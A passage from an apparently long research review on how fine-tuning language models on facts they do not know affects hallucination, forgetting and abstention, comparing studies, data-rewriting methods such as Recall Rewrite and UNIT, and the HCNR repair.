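A generic answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on made-up subjects. The models invented answers more often for relations where one simple mathematical map takes most subjects to their answers (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). On real relations of this kind, false answers were also more likely to be of the right type, such as a country when the question asked for one. A model might get a plausible answer by applying such a map to an unfamiliar name, in which case it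 would be using the name.

A more direct test would copy the base model's attention weights into the fine-tuned model while it answers and leave everything else unchanged. If the fine-tuned model then gave the right answers again, the change in attention would be causing the errors.

### The three views on the same tests

The table lists the results each view predicts for four tests. These predictions are for the simplest version of each view, and a more elaborate version can often fit the opposite result.

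| Test | Guessing | Interference | Attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like subjects or random identifiers | Similar forgetting | Far more from name-like subjects | Similar forgetting | Far more from name-like subjects |
| Relations absent from training | Harm wherever the answer format is the same | Harm where stored facts are similar | Harm where the wording is similar | Harm, but less than on trained relations |
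| Shared wording or shared meaning | No clear prediction | Whichever makes the internal representations more alike | More harm from shared wording | Mixed evidence |
| "I don't know" as the target for unknown facts | Less forgetting, more abstention | Less forgetting | Less forgetting | Less forgetting, more abstention |

The first test is the hardest to explain on the attention view. Kaplan and colleagues used the same training question for both kinds of subject. If its wording had taught the model to disregard names, the model should also have forgotten real towns after training on random identifiers, but it forgot almost none. The model also learned the randomly assigned countries of all the invented places, which it could do only by using their names, so it had not learned to disregard just the names that look like towns. The result is strong evidence for interference, although it covers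 only one relation.

Gekhman and colleagues found a milder form of harm to unrelated relations, but this is less help in telling the views apart. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, measured how the harm shrinks as test questions become less like the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to convergence on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. The model trained on known facts was more accurate than the one trained on unknown facts by 13.7 points on similar questions, 7.7 points on a separate set from the same source, and only 0.4 points on MMLU. Subjects, wording and answer format all become less similar to the training data across these tests, so each view can explain the trend. The one-layer theory by itself predicts no transfer between relations, because each relation has its own token. It can explain why training on questions about locations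 would affect questions about founders only when combined with Dang and colleagues' finding about shared wording.

In the two most relevant experiments on wording, Dang and colleagues changed the words around the name but kept the same kind of name, while Kaplan and colleagues changed the name but kept the words around it. A model's internal representation of a question presumably depends on both the name and the surrounding words, so the results are compatible, and interference could produce both of them. Kaplan and colleagues also did not fully separate meaning from spelling, since "Bergadena" both sounds like a real town and shares tokens with real towns.

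By contrast, Gong and colleagues found evidence that the harm does not spread mainly through shared wording. They had GPT-4o rephrase the test questions in three ways, from minor to radical. Accuracy fell, but the gap between models trained on known facts and those trained on unknown facts stayed large. If the harm spread mainly through shared wording, radical rephrasing should have closed much of that gap.

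Gong and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting a few answered questions from the known data into the prompt, in some cases with written-out reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it shrank from 13.7 points to 3.3 for the fully trained Llama model. They reported the set of examples that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which somewhat overstates the recovery. Even so, much of the missing knowledge must have been in the weights. The attention view requires this, but it is also compatible with interference, since new facts can outscore old ones without erasing them.

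Relabelling unknown facts with "I don't know" does not distinguish the views either. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, longer training cut the share of questions that the relabelled model answered from 58.7% to 55.6%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed the same. It lost about 2 right answers per 100 questions because it declined more often, compared with a loss of about 4 for the model trained on ordinary targets. The guessing and interference views can both explain this, since the relabelled model neither practised unsupported answers nor stored new facts. On the attention view, relabelling should keep the model attending to names, because it has to do so to tell whether they are familiar.

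The guessing and interference views can also both be true of the same model, since Kang and colleagues mainly studied how models make up answers to unfamiliar questions, and Kaplan and colleagues studied how they forget known facts. The model could invent a tank size for the Corvane 900 because training rewarded unsupported answers, and misplace Milan because it had learned about similar towns.

The attention view is best supported when training includes few or no well-known facts of the type in question. In that case, the harm appears early and does not depend on how many new facts the model has learned. Interference better explains the slow decline in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where half of the baseline training set was firmly known. The mechanism that causes most of the harm may therefore depend on the mix of training data.

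### An experiment that would separate them

One experiment could test all three views. It would start from a chat model that knows many real towns and usually declines to say where invented ones are. One copy would learn the countries of ten thousand places with names like Bergadena, and another would learn the countries of ten thousand random identifiers. The training question would be the same for both.

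The researchers would then ask both copies about real towns whose facts the model could recall before fine-tuning, and about invented towns that were in neither copy's training data. They would ask each question once in the training wording and once in a wording that shares few tokens with it. They would also ask the original chat model the same questions in both wordings, to control for differences in question difficulty.

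If training teaches a general habit of guessing, both copies should start giving locations for the invented towns instead of declining to answer. If similar names interfere, only the copy trained on places with similar names should forget real towns, and it should forget them in both wordings of the question. If the training question teaches the model to ignore names, both copies should forget real towns in the training wording but recall many of them in the other wording. More than one of these patterns could appear together. The test measures fabrication and forgetting in the same models, so it would show how much each mechanism contributes.

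## Whether unknown facts cause errors in real domain and instruction data

Developers adapt models to science or medicine, or teach them to follow instructions, using texts that are longer than the questions in the controlled experiments. A model may already know most of the facts in these texts. Some specialised models make more errors than general ones, but unknown facts may not be the reason. Studies that rewrite real training data to match what the model knows give better evidence.

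### Scientific models and their general counterparts

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, seven of which had extra training on scientific text. They paired each of the seven with a general-purpose model from the same family, such as SciLitLLM1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paired models had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

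Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, with 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt asks for a 200-word paragraph about a concept, such as silver nanoparticles or hate speech. A second prompt asks for references to support the paragraph.

The researchers looked for three types of error. The first was unverifiable claims. They split each paragraph into single claims, then used the tools OpenFActScore to check these against a survey paper on the concept and VeriScore to check them against Google results. The second was overclaiming, or putting a claim more strongly than the evidence allows. No tool measures this directly, so they scored how certain the wording sounded and the probability the model assigned to its own text. The third was false attribution, which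 they measured by looking up each reference in CrossRef, a database of publications.

The scientific models did slightly worse as a group. Their median score was 0.632 on OpenFActScore, compared with 0.667 for the general models, and 0.600 on VeriScore, compared with 0.647. These gaps are about 0.15 and 0.13 standard deviations, and the gap for references was 0.22. The scientific models also used slightly more assertive wording, while giving their own text lower probabilities.

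The pairs differed considerably. The table gives each general model's average score, followed by that of its scientific counterpart.

| General model | Scientific model | Claims supported by the survey paper | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
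| Qwen3-8B | S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B | S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Tulu-2-7B | SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B | SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Support for claims fell in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs, while the reference score fell in all seven. The researchers ran VeriScore on only three pairs. In one of them, OpenScholar-8B scored higher than its general counterpart, 0.629 to 0.604. They suggest it did better because it was designed to work with retrieved papers.

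Some of these differences come from the length of the answers. The reference score measures whether a model gives real references and whether it gives enough of them, with a target of five. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57. SciTulu-70B gave 2.1 references per prompt on average and Tulu-2-70B gave 5.1, so SciTulu-70B would have scored lower even if it had invented no more references than Tulu-2-70B.

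VeriScore works in a similar way, with a target of 19 claims. If a paragraph makes n claims and a share p of them is supported, the score is

2pn / (n + 19)

as long as no more than 19 claims are supported. SciLitLLM1.5-7B made 14.4 claims per paragraph, compared with 17.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the two models were equally accurate, the shorter paragraphs alone would lower the score from Qwen's 0.594 to about 0.54. SciLitLLM1.5-7B actually scored 0.549, so this gap is no evidence that its claims were less accurate.

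The automatic checkers are also rather unreliable. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had two people with a degree in each field judge 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, Perplexity's search-based model. The two judges agreed on whether a claim was factual 72% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. VeriScore agreed with the human judgments 69% of the time (kappa 0.27) and OpenFActScore 61% of the time (kappa 0.05), which is hardly better than chance. VeriScore may have done better partly because the judges saw the search results it had used. Those results were not always scholarly, and for arts and humanities VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than any other website.

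The reference check was much more reliable and agreed with a manual check on 90% of 115 references. The best-supported finding is therefore that the scientific models gave fewer real references, whether or not they also invented more.

### What the pairs leave open

Even a reliable difference between paired models would not show that unknown facts caused it. SciLitLLM received continued pretraining on textbooks and journals, then fine-tuning on more than three million instructions. S1-Base received continued pretraining on 170 million scientific papers, and SciTulu received only supervised fine-tuning. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for these differences in method and data.

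Most of the general models had also been instruction-tuned, and often trained further after that. The scientific training could have undone some of the effects of this earlier training, or the scientific version may have started from the base model and never had it. Either could lead the scientific version to make more errors, even if it already knew every fact in the scientific data. Nobody tested which of those facts the models knew beforehand.

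SciTulu's developers mixed scientific tasks with the general instruction data used for Tulu 2, and the models' claims remained about as well supported as before. Keeping the old training data may have prevented a decline. But both SciTulu models come from one family, and their scientific tasks may have contained fewer unknown facts.

### Medical models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) compared the accuracy of seven medical language models on exam-style questions with that of the models they were built from, using the best prompt for each model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%.

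*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) extended the comparison to ten language models and added questions about clinical notes. On these questions, the medical models were better in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and worse in 56.7%. A clinical note contains much of the information needed to answer, so the losses suggest that the models had become worse at reading or following the task, not only that they had forgotten facts. The medical models had also learned from continued pretraining on biomedical text, so these results provide little evidence about supervised fine-tuning. Questions with a fixed set of answers also can't show whether a model invents things.

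Unpaired comparisons can show larger gaps. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), three medical models hallucinated at rates of 45% to 57%, compared with 21% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the medical models were built on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B, all of which are older than Llama 3.1. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, reports a median hallucination-free rate of 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones, but these are also groups of different models.

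Other results show no harm. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), the medical models MedGemma and HuatuoGPT hallucinated on 64% of prompts, compared with 67% for general models. The test had only 131 prompts, so the three-point gap is about four prompts. The researchers had also selected prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always hallucinated, which may have favoured the medical models.

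Training directly on accurate medical text did no visible harm either. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia text about 500 medical terms, then asked them about other terms. The share of correct claims rose from 35% to 57% for Mistral and from 33% to 49% for Llama 2, and stayed at 44% for Gemma. But the answers also became much shorter, from 66 claims to 9 for Mistral, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate. Training Llama 2 on book and film plot summaries instead lowered its accuracy from 47% to 26%, even though its answers were also shorter. So training on accurate text can make a model less accurate, but it does not always do so. None of these comparisons covers law.

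### Accurate training data that made models less accurate

Experiments that train the same model on different versions of the data come closer to isolating the effect of unknown facts. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies, and about 39% of the claims were correct. The figure rose to 55% when the model could consult retrieved documents.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies it had written with the documents and another on biographies it had written without them. The biographies written with the documents were more accurate, but the copy trained on them was less accurate, with 35.7% of its claims correct compared with 37.9% for the other copy. The researchers attribute this to the documents having introduced facts that were new to the model.

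This gap is small for a test of 183 people, but it became much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to favour biographies written with the help of documents over its own, accuracy fell to 23.5%. When they trained it to favour the more accurate of two of its own biographies, accuracy rose to 41.6%.

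They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on ordinary instruction data, using 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims per biography when shown five example biographies in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 false claims. Because the number of correct claims also rose, forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the extra errors. The model seems to have learned to write longer, more detailed answers than its knowledge could support, which is closer to fabrication than to forgetting.

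The paper's remedy, also called FLAME, keeps the human responses to prompts such as requests for a story but replaces the responses to factual prompts with answers sampled from the base model. This reduced false claims to 19.5 per biography, with 19.9 correct ones. The model followed instructions about as well as before.

### Removing the claims a model is least sure of

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents UNITcut (UNIT for short), a method that keeps the human responses but removes the unfamiliar parts. It splits each response into claims, measures how uncertain the base model is about each one, and drops the most uncertain quarter. A language model then joins the remaining claims into a fluent answer.

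The uncertainty measure is designed to ignore differences in wording. For each token in a claim, it divides the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total probability of all alternatives that make the same kind of claim. Suppose a response about a sprayer says that "the tank holds twelve litres". If the model gives "twelve" and "12" a combined probability of 30%, and other numbers 60%, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Multiplying the ratios for all the tokens gives the model's confidence in the claim.

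Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. They tested both models on biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about real things and people, many of which have no Wikipedia page. UNIT made the models more accurate on both tests in all 16 combinations of model and training data they tried. With the full LFRQA data, UNIT raised the share of correct claims from 50% to 71% in Llama's biographies and from 50% to 54% in Qwen's.

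Even with only three epochs of training, Llama's biographies became less accurate as the amount of ordinary LFRQA data increased, though Qwen's did not. Ye and colleagues' experiments also showed that a short training run did not prevent harm.

But UNIT also shortens the training responses, and a model trained on shorter responses may make fewer errors because its answers contain fewer claims. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers as less informative after the filtering. UNIT also removes a quarter of the claims regardless of how many are unknown to the model.

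*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* controls for this by comparing training on Wikipedia text with training on text that the model wrote itself and the researchers checked against Wikipedia. Both sets contained supported claims, with the same number in each training example. For biographies, Llama 2 was 61% accurate after training on its own checked claims and 33% accurate after training on Wikipedia text. The figures were 70% and 55% for Mistral, and 58% and 36% for Gemma.

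This is good evidence that familiarity matters, separately from accuracy and length. But some of the gap may come from repetition, because the researchers had ten generated texts for each subject and only one Wikipedia text, so they trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps.

### Splitting a response into claims and testing each one

Becker and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions, using the base models Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. They also developed Recall Rewrite, a more direct way to find out what a model knows. They trained the models on 3,468 English prompts from Open Assistant, each with a human response.

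Recall Rewrite first uses GPT-5-mini to split each response into claims, 18.5 on average. It keeps all the claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and claims that follow from the prompt. These made up about 38% of the total.

GPT-5-mini writes five questions about each of the other claims. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Requiring two questions with supporting answers guards against a question that gives the answer away, and allowing up to two with contradicting answers makes room for questions that are too vague.

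One response correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten of its answers, Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. GPT-5-mini therefore rewrote the response without the 85% figure. If too little remains after such cuts, GPT-5-mini replaces the response with a statement that the model has insufficient information.

Of the claims that required knowledge, 79% counted as known for Qwen 3 4B and 81% for OLMo 3 7B. About a fifth of the factual content in this instruction set was therefore unknown, much less than the half used in many controlled experiments.

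Some of these labels are wrong. One response said Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers supported the claim, but answers to three of the questions named the wrong city, so the method discarded it. About 19% of the discarded claims had no contradicting answers and were discarded because too few answers supported them.

### Changing only the share of known claims

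To test whether unknown claims cause errors, Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the data. Each version used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 that declined to answer. The versions differed only in the share of known claims among those requiring knowledge. The researchers then asked each model to write 500 biographies and asked it about 500 WildHalu subjects.

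| Known claims in training | Biography claims supported | Biographies declined | True biography claims | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 | 79.0% |

Training only on known claims clearly made the answers more reliable. Nearly all of the drop in reliability occurred as the share of known claims fell from 100% to 50%, whereas for PaLM 2-S the drop had been proportional to the share of unknown claims.

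The number of declined biographies may help explain this. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals to answer, but only the first learned to decline often. The first model knew every fact it was trained to state. The other two were also trained to state facts they did not know, so not knowing a fact was a poor guide to when they should decline. Kang and colleagues had seen something similar when they placed "I don't know" labels at random.

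Becker and colleagues' training responses also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last, because there were fewer unknown claims to use. This probably did not create the result, since longer training responses should encourage longer answers with more errors. A more important limit is that the percentage of supported claims excludes biographies that a model declined to write. The first model declined to write about many of the hardest people, which raises its score.

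The experiment mainly measures fabrication, because nobody had checked whether the base model had learned about the people in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning on the Open Assistant data, the model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer it may never have learned about, as a Swedish singer who competed in Eurovision. We therefore have evidence that unknown claims in real instruction data make a model more likely to fabricate, but not that they make it lose facts it had already learned.

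### Four ways to match the data to the model

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with FLAME, UNIT and another new method, Evidence Rewrite. Evidence Rewrite starts like FLAME, with the base model's own answer to a factual prompt, but then has the base model expand that answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. Without the expansion, the filtering would leave very little. The table gives the results for Qwen 3 4B.

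| Training data | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | True biography claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did not improve on the original responses, although it had helped Llama 2 70B in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The model's size is a plausible reason. A 4-billion-parameter model gets many facts wrong when it writes its own training data, and fine-tuning then trains it to repeat them. Evidence Rewrite, which removes unsupported claims, did better. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also found that self-written text was much more useful when its claims were filtered than when they were selected at random.

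UNIT's result is perhaps the most useful for a developer. In biographies, its model made almost exactly as many true claims as the model trained on the original responses, but about a third fewer false ones (about 6,100 instead of 9,000, calculated from the percentages). It declined no more often, so declining difficult questions cannot explain the reduction.

Recall Rewrite reduced false claims the most, to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of true ones. Becker and colleagues also give a score that counts every declined biography as fully correct. Recall Rewrite rises from 34% to 76% on that score, which greatly exaggerates how much better the model writes.

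A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people for whom both models wrote a biography. The Recall Rewrite model made an average of 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims about each person (56% true), while the model trained on the original responses made 14.7 true and 15.6 false ones (49% true). The gain is then about 8 points instead of 20, so most of the apparent improvement comes from declining to write about the other people.

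### The price of Recall Rewrite

The Recall Rewrite model was usually right when it declined to write a biography. It declined for 252 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the claims made by the model trained on the original responses were true. That model was mostly correct about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The model made more mistakes of this kind on other subjects. It declined 55 WildHalu questions, including eight that the other model answered mostly correctly. One of the eight was about Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, and all 21 claims in the other model's answer were true.

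Becker and colleagues also tested the models on unanswerable questions, which earlier researchers had made by replacing nouns in real questions with invented concepts. The Recall Rewrite model declined to answer 79% of these, and the model trained on the original responses declined 51%. But the published scores imply that the Recall Rewrite model also declined about 47% of the answerable questions in the same test, versus 24% for the other model.

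Some of this excess caution comes from the rewriting. GPT-5-mini sometimes replaced a whole response with a refusal after removing only one minor claim, and in seven cases after removing none. Responses containing code were especially likely to be replaced. The fine-tuned model declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, but its average score on four tests of general ability was only 0.9 points lower than after fine-tuning on the original responses.

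Recall Rewrite also takes a lot of computing. It required almost 400,000 answers from Qwen 3 4B, and the GPT-5-mini calls cost $43.98 for the 3,468 examples. At that rate, the GPT-5-mini calls alone would cost about $12,700 for a million examples. Becker and colleagues see the method more as a precise diagnostic tool than as a complete recipe for large datasets.

Like filtering short questions, these methods would remove the sprayer firm's tank sizes. Wu and colleagues propose a variant that keeps every fact but adds a list of the claims the base model was uncertain about, so the fine-tuned model learns to flag such claims in its answers.

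### Training after supervised fine-tuning

Developers rarely stop at supervised fine-tuning, and later stages can change how much a model hallucinates. Becker and colleagues measured this in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | True biography claims | Biographies declined |
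|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| After DPO | 76.6% | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Base model with Recall Rewrite only | 82.7% | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

The later stages made the biographies much more reliable, partly because the model learned to decline some requests. The model made more true claims at the end than after supervised fine-tuning, even though it wrote 220 fewer biographies. Results on WildHalu changed little.

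For biographies, by contrast, Lin and colleagues had found that ordinary DPO lowered Llama 2 70B's share of correct claims from 44.7% to 42.3%, because the training favoured longer, more detailed answers. When they added pairs that favoured the more accurate answer and started from the FLAME version of the model, the share was 47.9%. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase fabrication, depending on which answers it rewards.

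OLMo did better on WildHalu with Recall Rewrite than with the full sequence of stages, but somewhat worse on biographies. Becker and colleagues did not test whether a model that starts with Recall Rewrite would gain as much from the later stages.

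## Whether fine-tuned models lose the awareness of what they do not know

A chat model can decline a question about the Corvane 900, the sprayer that does not exist, only if its internal states differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and that difference affects what it writes. Li and colleagues call the first condition self-knowledge and the second self-expression, and they count a model as honest only if it has both. If a fine-tuned model invents a tank size instead of declining, either could have failed.

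If fine-tuning has erased the model's internal distinction between questions it can and cannot answer, the sprayer firm has to teach the model that distinction again. If the distinction is still there but no longer affects the output, a small repair might be enough.

### A quick recovery

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuned models are still aware of what they do not know and fail only to express it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already declined some questions, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts. Every HotpotQA question has an answer, so nothing in this training encouraged the model to decline.

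Shi and colleagues measured abstention on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on a false premise (a question of this type would be "How many eggs does a cow lay in a week?"). The fine-tuned model declined far fewer of these than the original had. They then trained the fine-tuned model on a dataset that gave "I don't know" as the target for questions it should decline. Abstention rebounded after only 60 weight updates, which they thought was too fast for a model that had to relearn its limits from scratch.

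The researchers also trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, at each layer to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal states. Classifiers trained on the fine-tuned model worked well, and so did classifiers trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The internal difference between answerable and unanswerable questions had therefore survived fine-tuning in much the same form, although the model now acted on it less often.

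### Putting some of the old weights back

If a fine-tuned model is still aware of what it does not know and only fails to express it, it should be possible to fix the fault without retraining the whole model. Shi and colleagues propose a five-step repair called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), in which a "neuron" is one row of a weight matrix.

1. Score every neuron twice, once on 128 abstention examples and once on 128 examples of the task. The score is the average squared gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss depends on that neuron.
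2. Rank the neurons in each matrix by *s*ₐ × log(*s*ₐ / *s*ₜ), where *s*ₐ is the abstention score and *s*ₜ the task score, and keep the top half. A neuron with scores of 4 and 1 gets about 5.5, while one with scores of 4 and 4 gets zero, because restoring it would damage the task.
3. Measure how far fine-tuning moved these neurons in each layer, and keep the 40% of layers where they moved most.
4. Reset the chosen neurons to their values before fine-tuning. Half the neurons in 40% of the layers comes to 20% of the weights.
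5. Adjust the restored neurons slightly. They now work alongside neurons that fine-tuning has changed, so their old values no longer produce the old behaviour. The method calculates a correction that brings each layer's output on the abstention examples back towards the original.

The repair took about four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 9 to 43 minutes for the other methods, which retrain the fine-tuned model.

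### What the repaired model declines

On a test that mixes questions about real and non-existent concepts, HCNR raised the F1 score from 35.5 to 71.9. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%.

Refusing too many questions can inflate this F1 score. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 67, because it refuses all the unanswerable questions and half its refusals are correct. Shi and colleagues therefore also report the difference between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, which would be zero for this model.

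With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the two scores together reveal the refusal rates themselves. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions declined and *a* the share of answerable ones, the gap is *u* − *a* and

F1 = 2*u* / (1 + *u* + *a*)

The last two columns below come from solving these equations, assuming that half the questions are unanswerable, as in UnknownBench, the collection that contains this test.

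| Treatment of the HotpotQA model | F1 | Gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 13.8 | 30.65 | 24% | 10% |
| Examples of declining in the prompt | 8.6 | 3.3 | 30.65 | 5% | 1% |
| "I don't know" data mixed into the HotpotQA training | 67.0 | 1.4 | 29.15 | 100% | 99% |
| Further fine-tuning on "I don't know" data | 68.3 | 8.9 | 27.05 | 98% | 89% |
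| DPO on "I don't know" data | 69.5 | 14.4 | 29.00 | 98% | 83% |
| ORPO, another preference method | 70.0 | 24.0 | 29.60 | 89% | 65% |
| HCNR | 71.9 | 35.8 | 30.30 | 82% | 46% |

HCNR is the best of these methods because its model is much better than the others at distinguishing questions it should answer from questions it should decline. But that model also declines nearly half the questions it should answer. The other trained models decline most questions of either kind, which is not apparent from their F1 scores of 67 to 70.

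The table also weakens the argument from the 60 updates. When run in full, the same type of training made the model decline almost everything and narrowed the gap from 13.8 to 8.9 points. A fast rebound in refusals might therefore show only that a model can quickly learn to say "I don't know" more often.

The success of HCNR does not settle which view is right either, because restoring the original weights would help whether the model had lost its self-knowledge or only the ability to express it. The choice of neurons also matters less than the method's name suggests. Averaged over five tests, the gap was 31 points without repair, 36 when the researchers restored random neurons and then applied the correction, and 43 with the full method.

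The classifiers are therefore the best remaining evidence for the expression view. They were tested on FalseQA, the only one of the five tests on which HCNR narrowed the gap, from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

### What the classifiers could be reading

A false premise differs from an unknown fact. A reader can tell that "How many eggs does a cow lay?" is faulty without searching their memory, because "cow" and "eggs" clash. "What is the tank size of the Corvane 900?" is an ordinary question, but the model doesn't know the answer. A classifier that separates the questions in FalseQA may be detecting odd combinations of words, and fine-tuning on HotpotQA would be unlikely to affect that ability.

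*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can get better at refusing questions about invented entities without getting better at refusing those in FalseQA. The paper compares two methods of training Qwen3 8B to abstain. The model refused 78.2% of questions about invented entities after training with an older method and 94.5% with the paper's own method, but it refused about 67.5% of FalseQA questions with either.

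They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer ordinary trivia questions correctly, using the model's internal state just before it began to answer. The classifier predicted well for questions far from its decision boundary, but for the tenth of questions nearest the boundary it scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this drop is expected, because these are the questions it could least clearly classify. The result still suggests that for many ordinary facts, the model has no sharp internal division between known and unknown that fine-tuning could preserve or destroy.

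A classifier can detect a clear signal in a model's internal states even if that signal has no effect on the output, so detecting it does not show that it affected when the original model declined to answer. One could test this by shifting the fine-tuned model's internal states along the direction that the classifier found. If the model then declined more unanswerable questions, but no more answerable ones, the signal would have the effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to it.

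My reading of the evidence would be stronger if such a test existed for unknown facts. The expression view is plausible for questions that are obviously strange, but it is largely untested for questions like the one about the Corvane 900.

### Facts that are stored but do not come out

Even models that have not been fine-tuned on new facts fail to express some of what they have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found on average 40% more knowledge in three models when they ranked possible answers by internal states than when they used outputs alone. A mismatch between internal signals and output is therefore evidence of damage from fine-tuning only if it grows during fine-tuning, as it did on FalseQA.

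Calderon and colleagues found that models can store facts they cannot directly recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure pages. Models also did worse when a question gave the answer and asked for the subject, but this disadvantage disappeared when they could choose from a list.

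Smaller models store fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Most fine-tuning experiments use models towards the lower end of that range, so the "unknown" facts in those experiments are probably a mixture of facts the model hasn't stored and facts it has stored but can't retrieve.

It can be hard to say what a model doesn't know, because it may have stored a fact that it can't produce. "I don't know" then accurately describes what the model can do, but more training might have made the fact available. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding the few attempts that produce the right answer, which makes it the model's usual answer without adding new knowledge. The method only works if the right answer turns up occasionally, so it can't supply facts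 the model has never read, such as the tank size of an unfamiliar sprayer.

### Labelling unknown questions "I don't know"

The standard way to train abstention goes back to R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model first answers every training question, and "I don't know" replaces the reference answer wherever the model was wrong. The model then goes through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the relabelled data. The same kind of relabelling protected PaLM 2 from forgetting late in fine-tuning, but the model also gave fewer right answers.

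The labels are rather crude. An and colleagues point out that one lucky guess marks a fact as known, and one badly formatted answer marks it as unknown. A fact that the model has stored but failed to recall also gets the label "I don't know".

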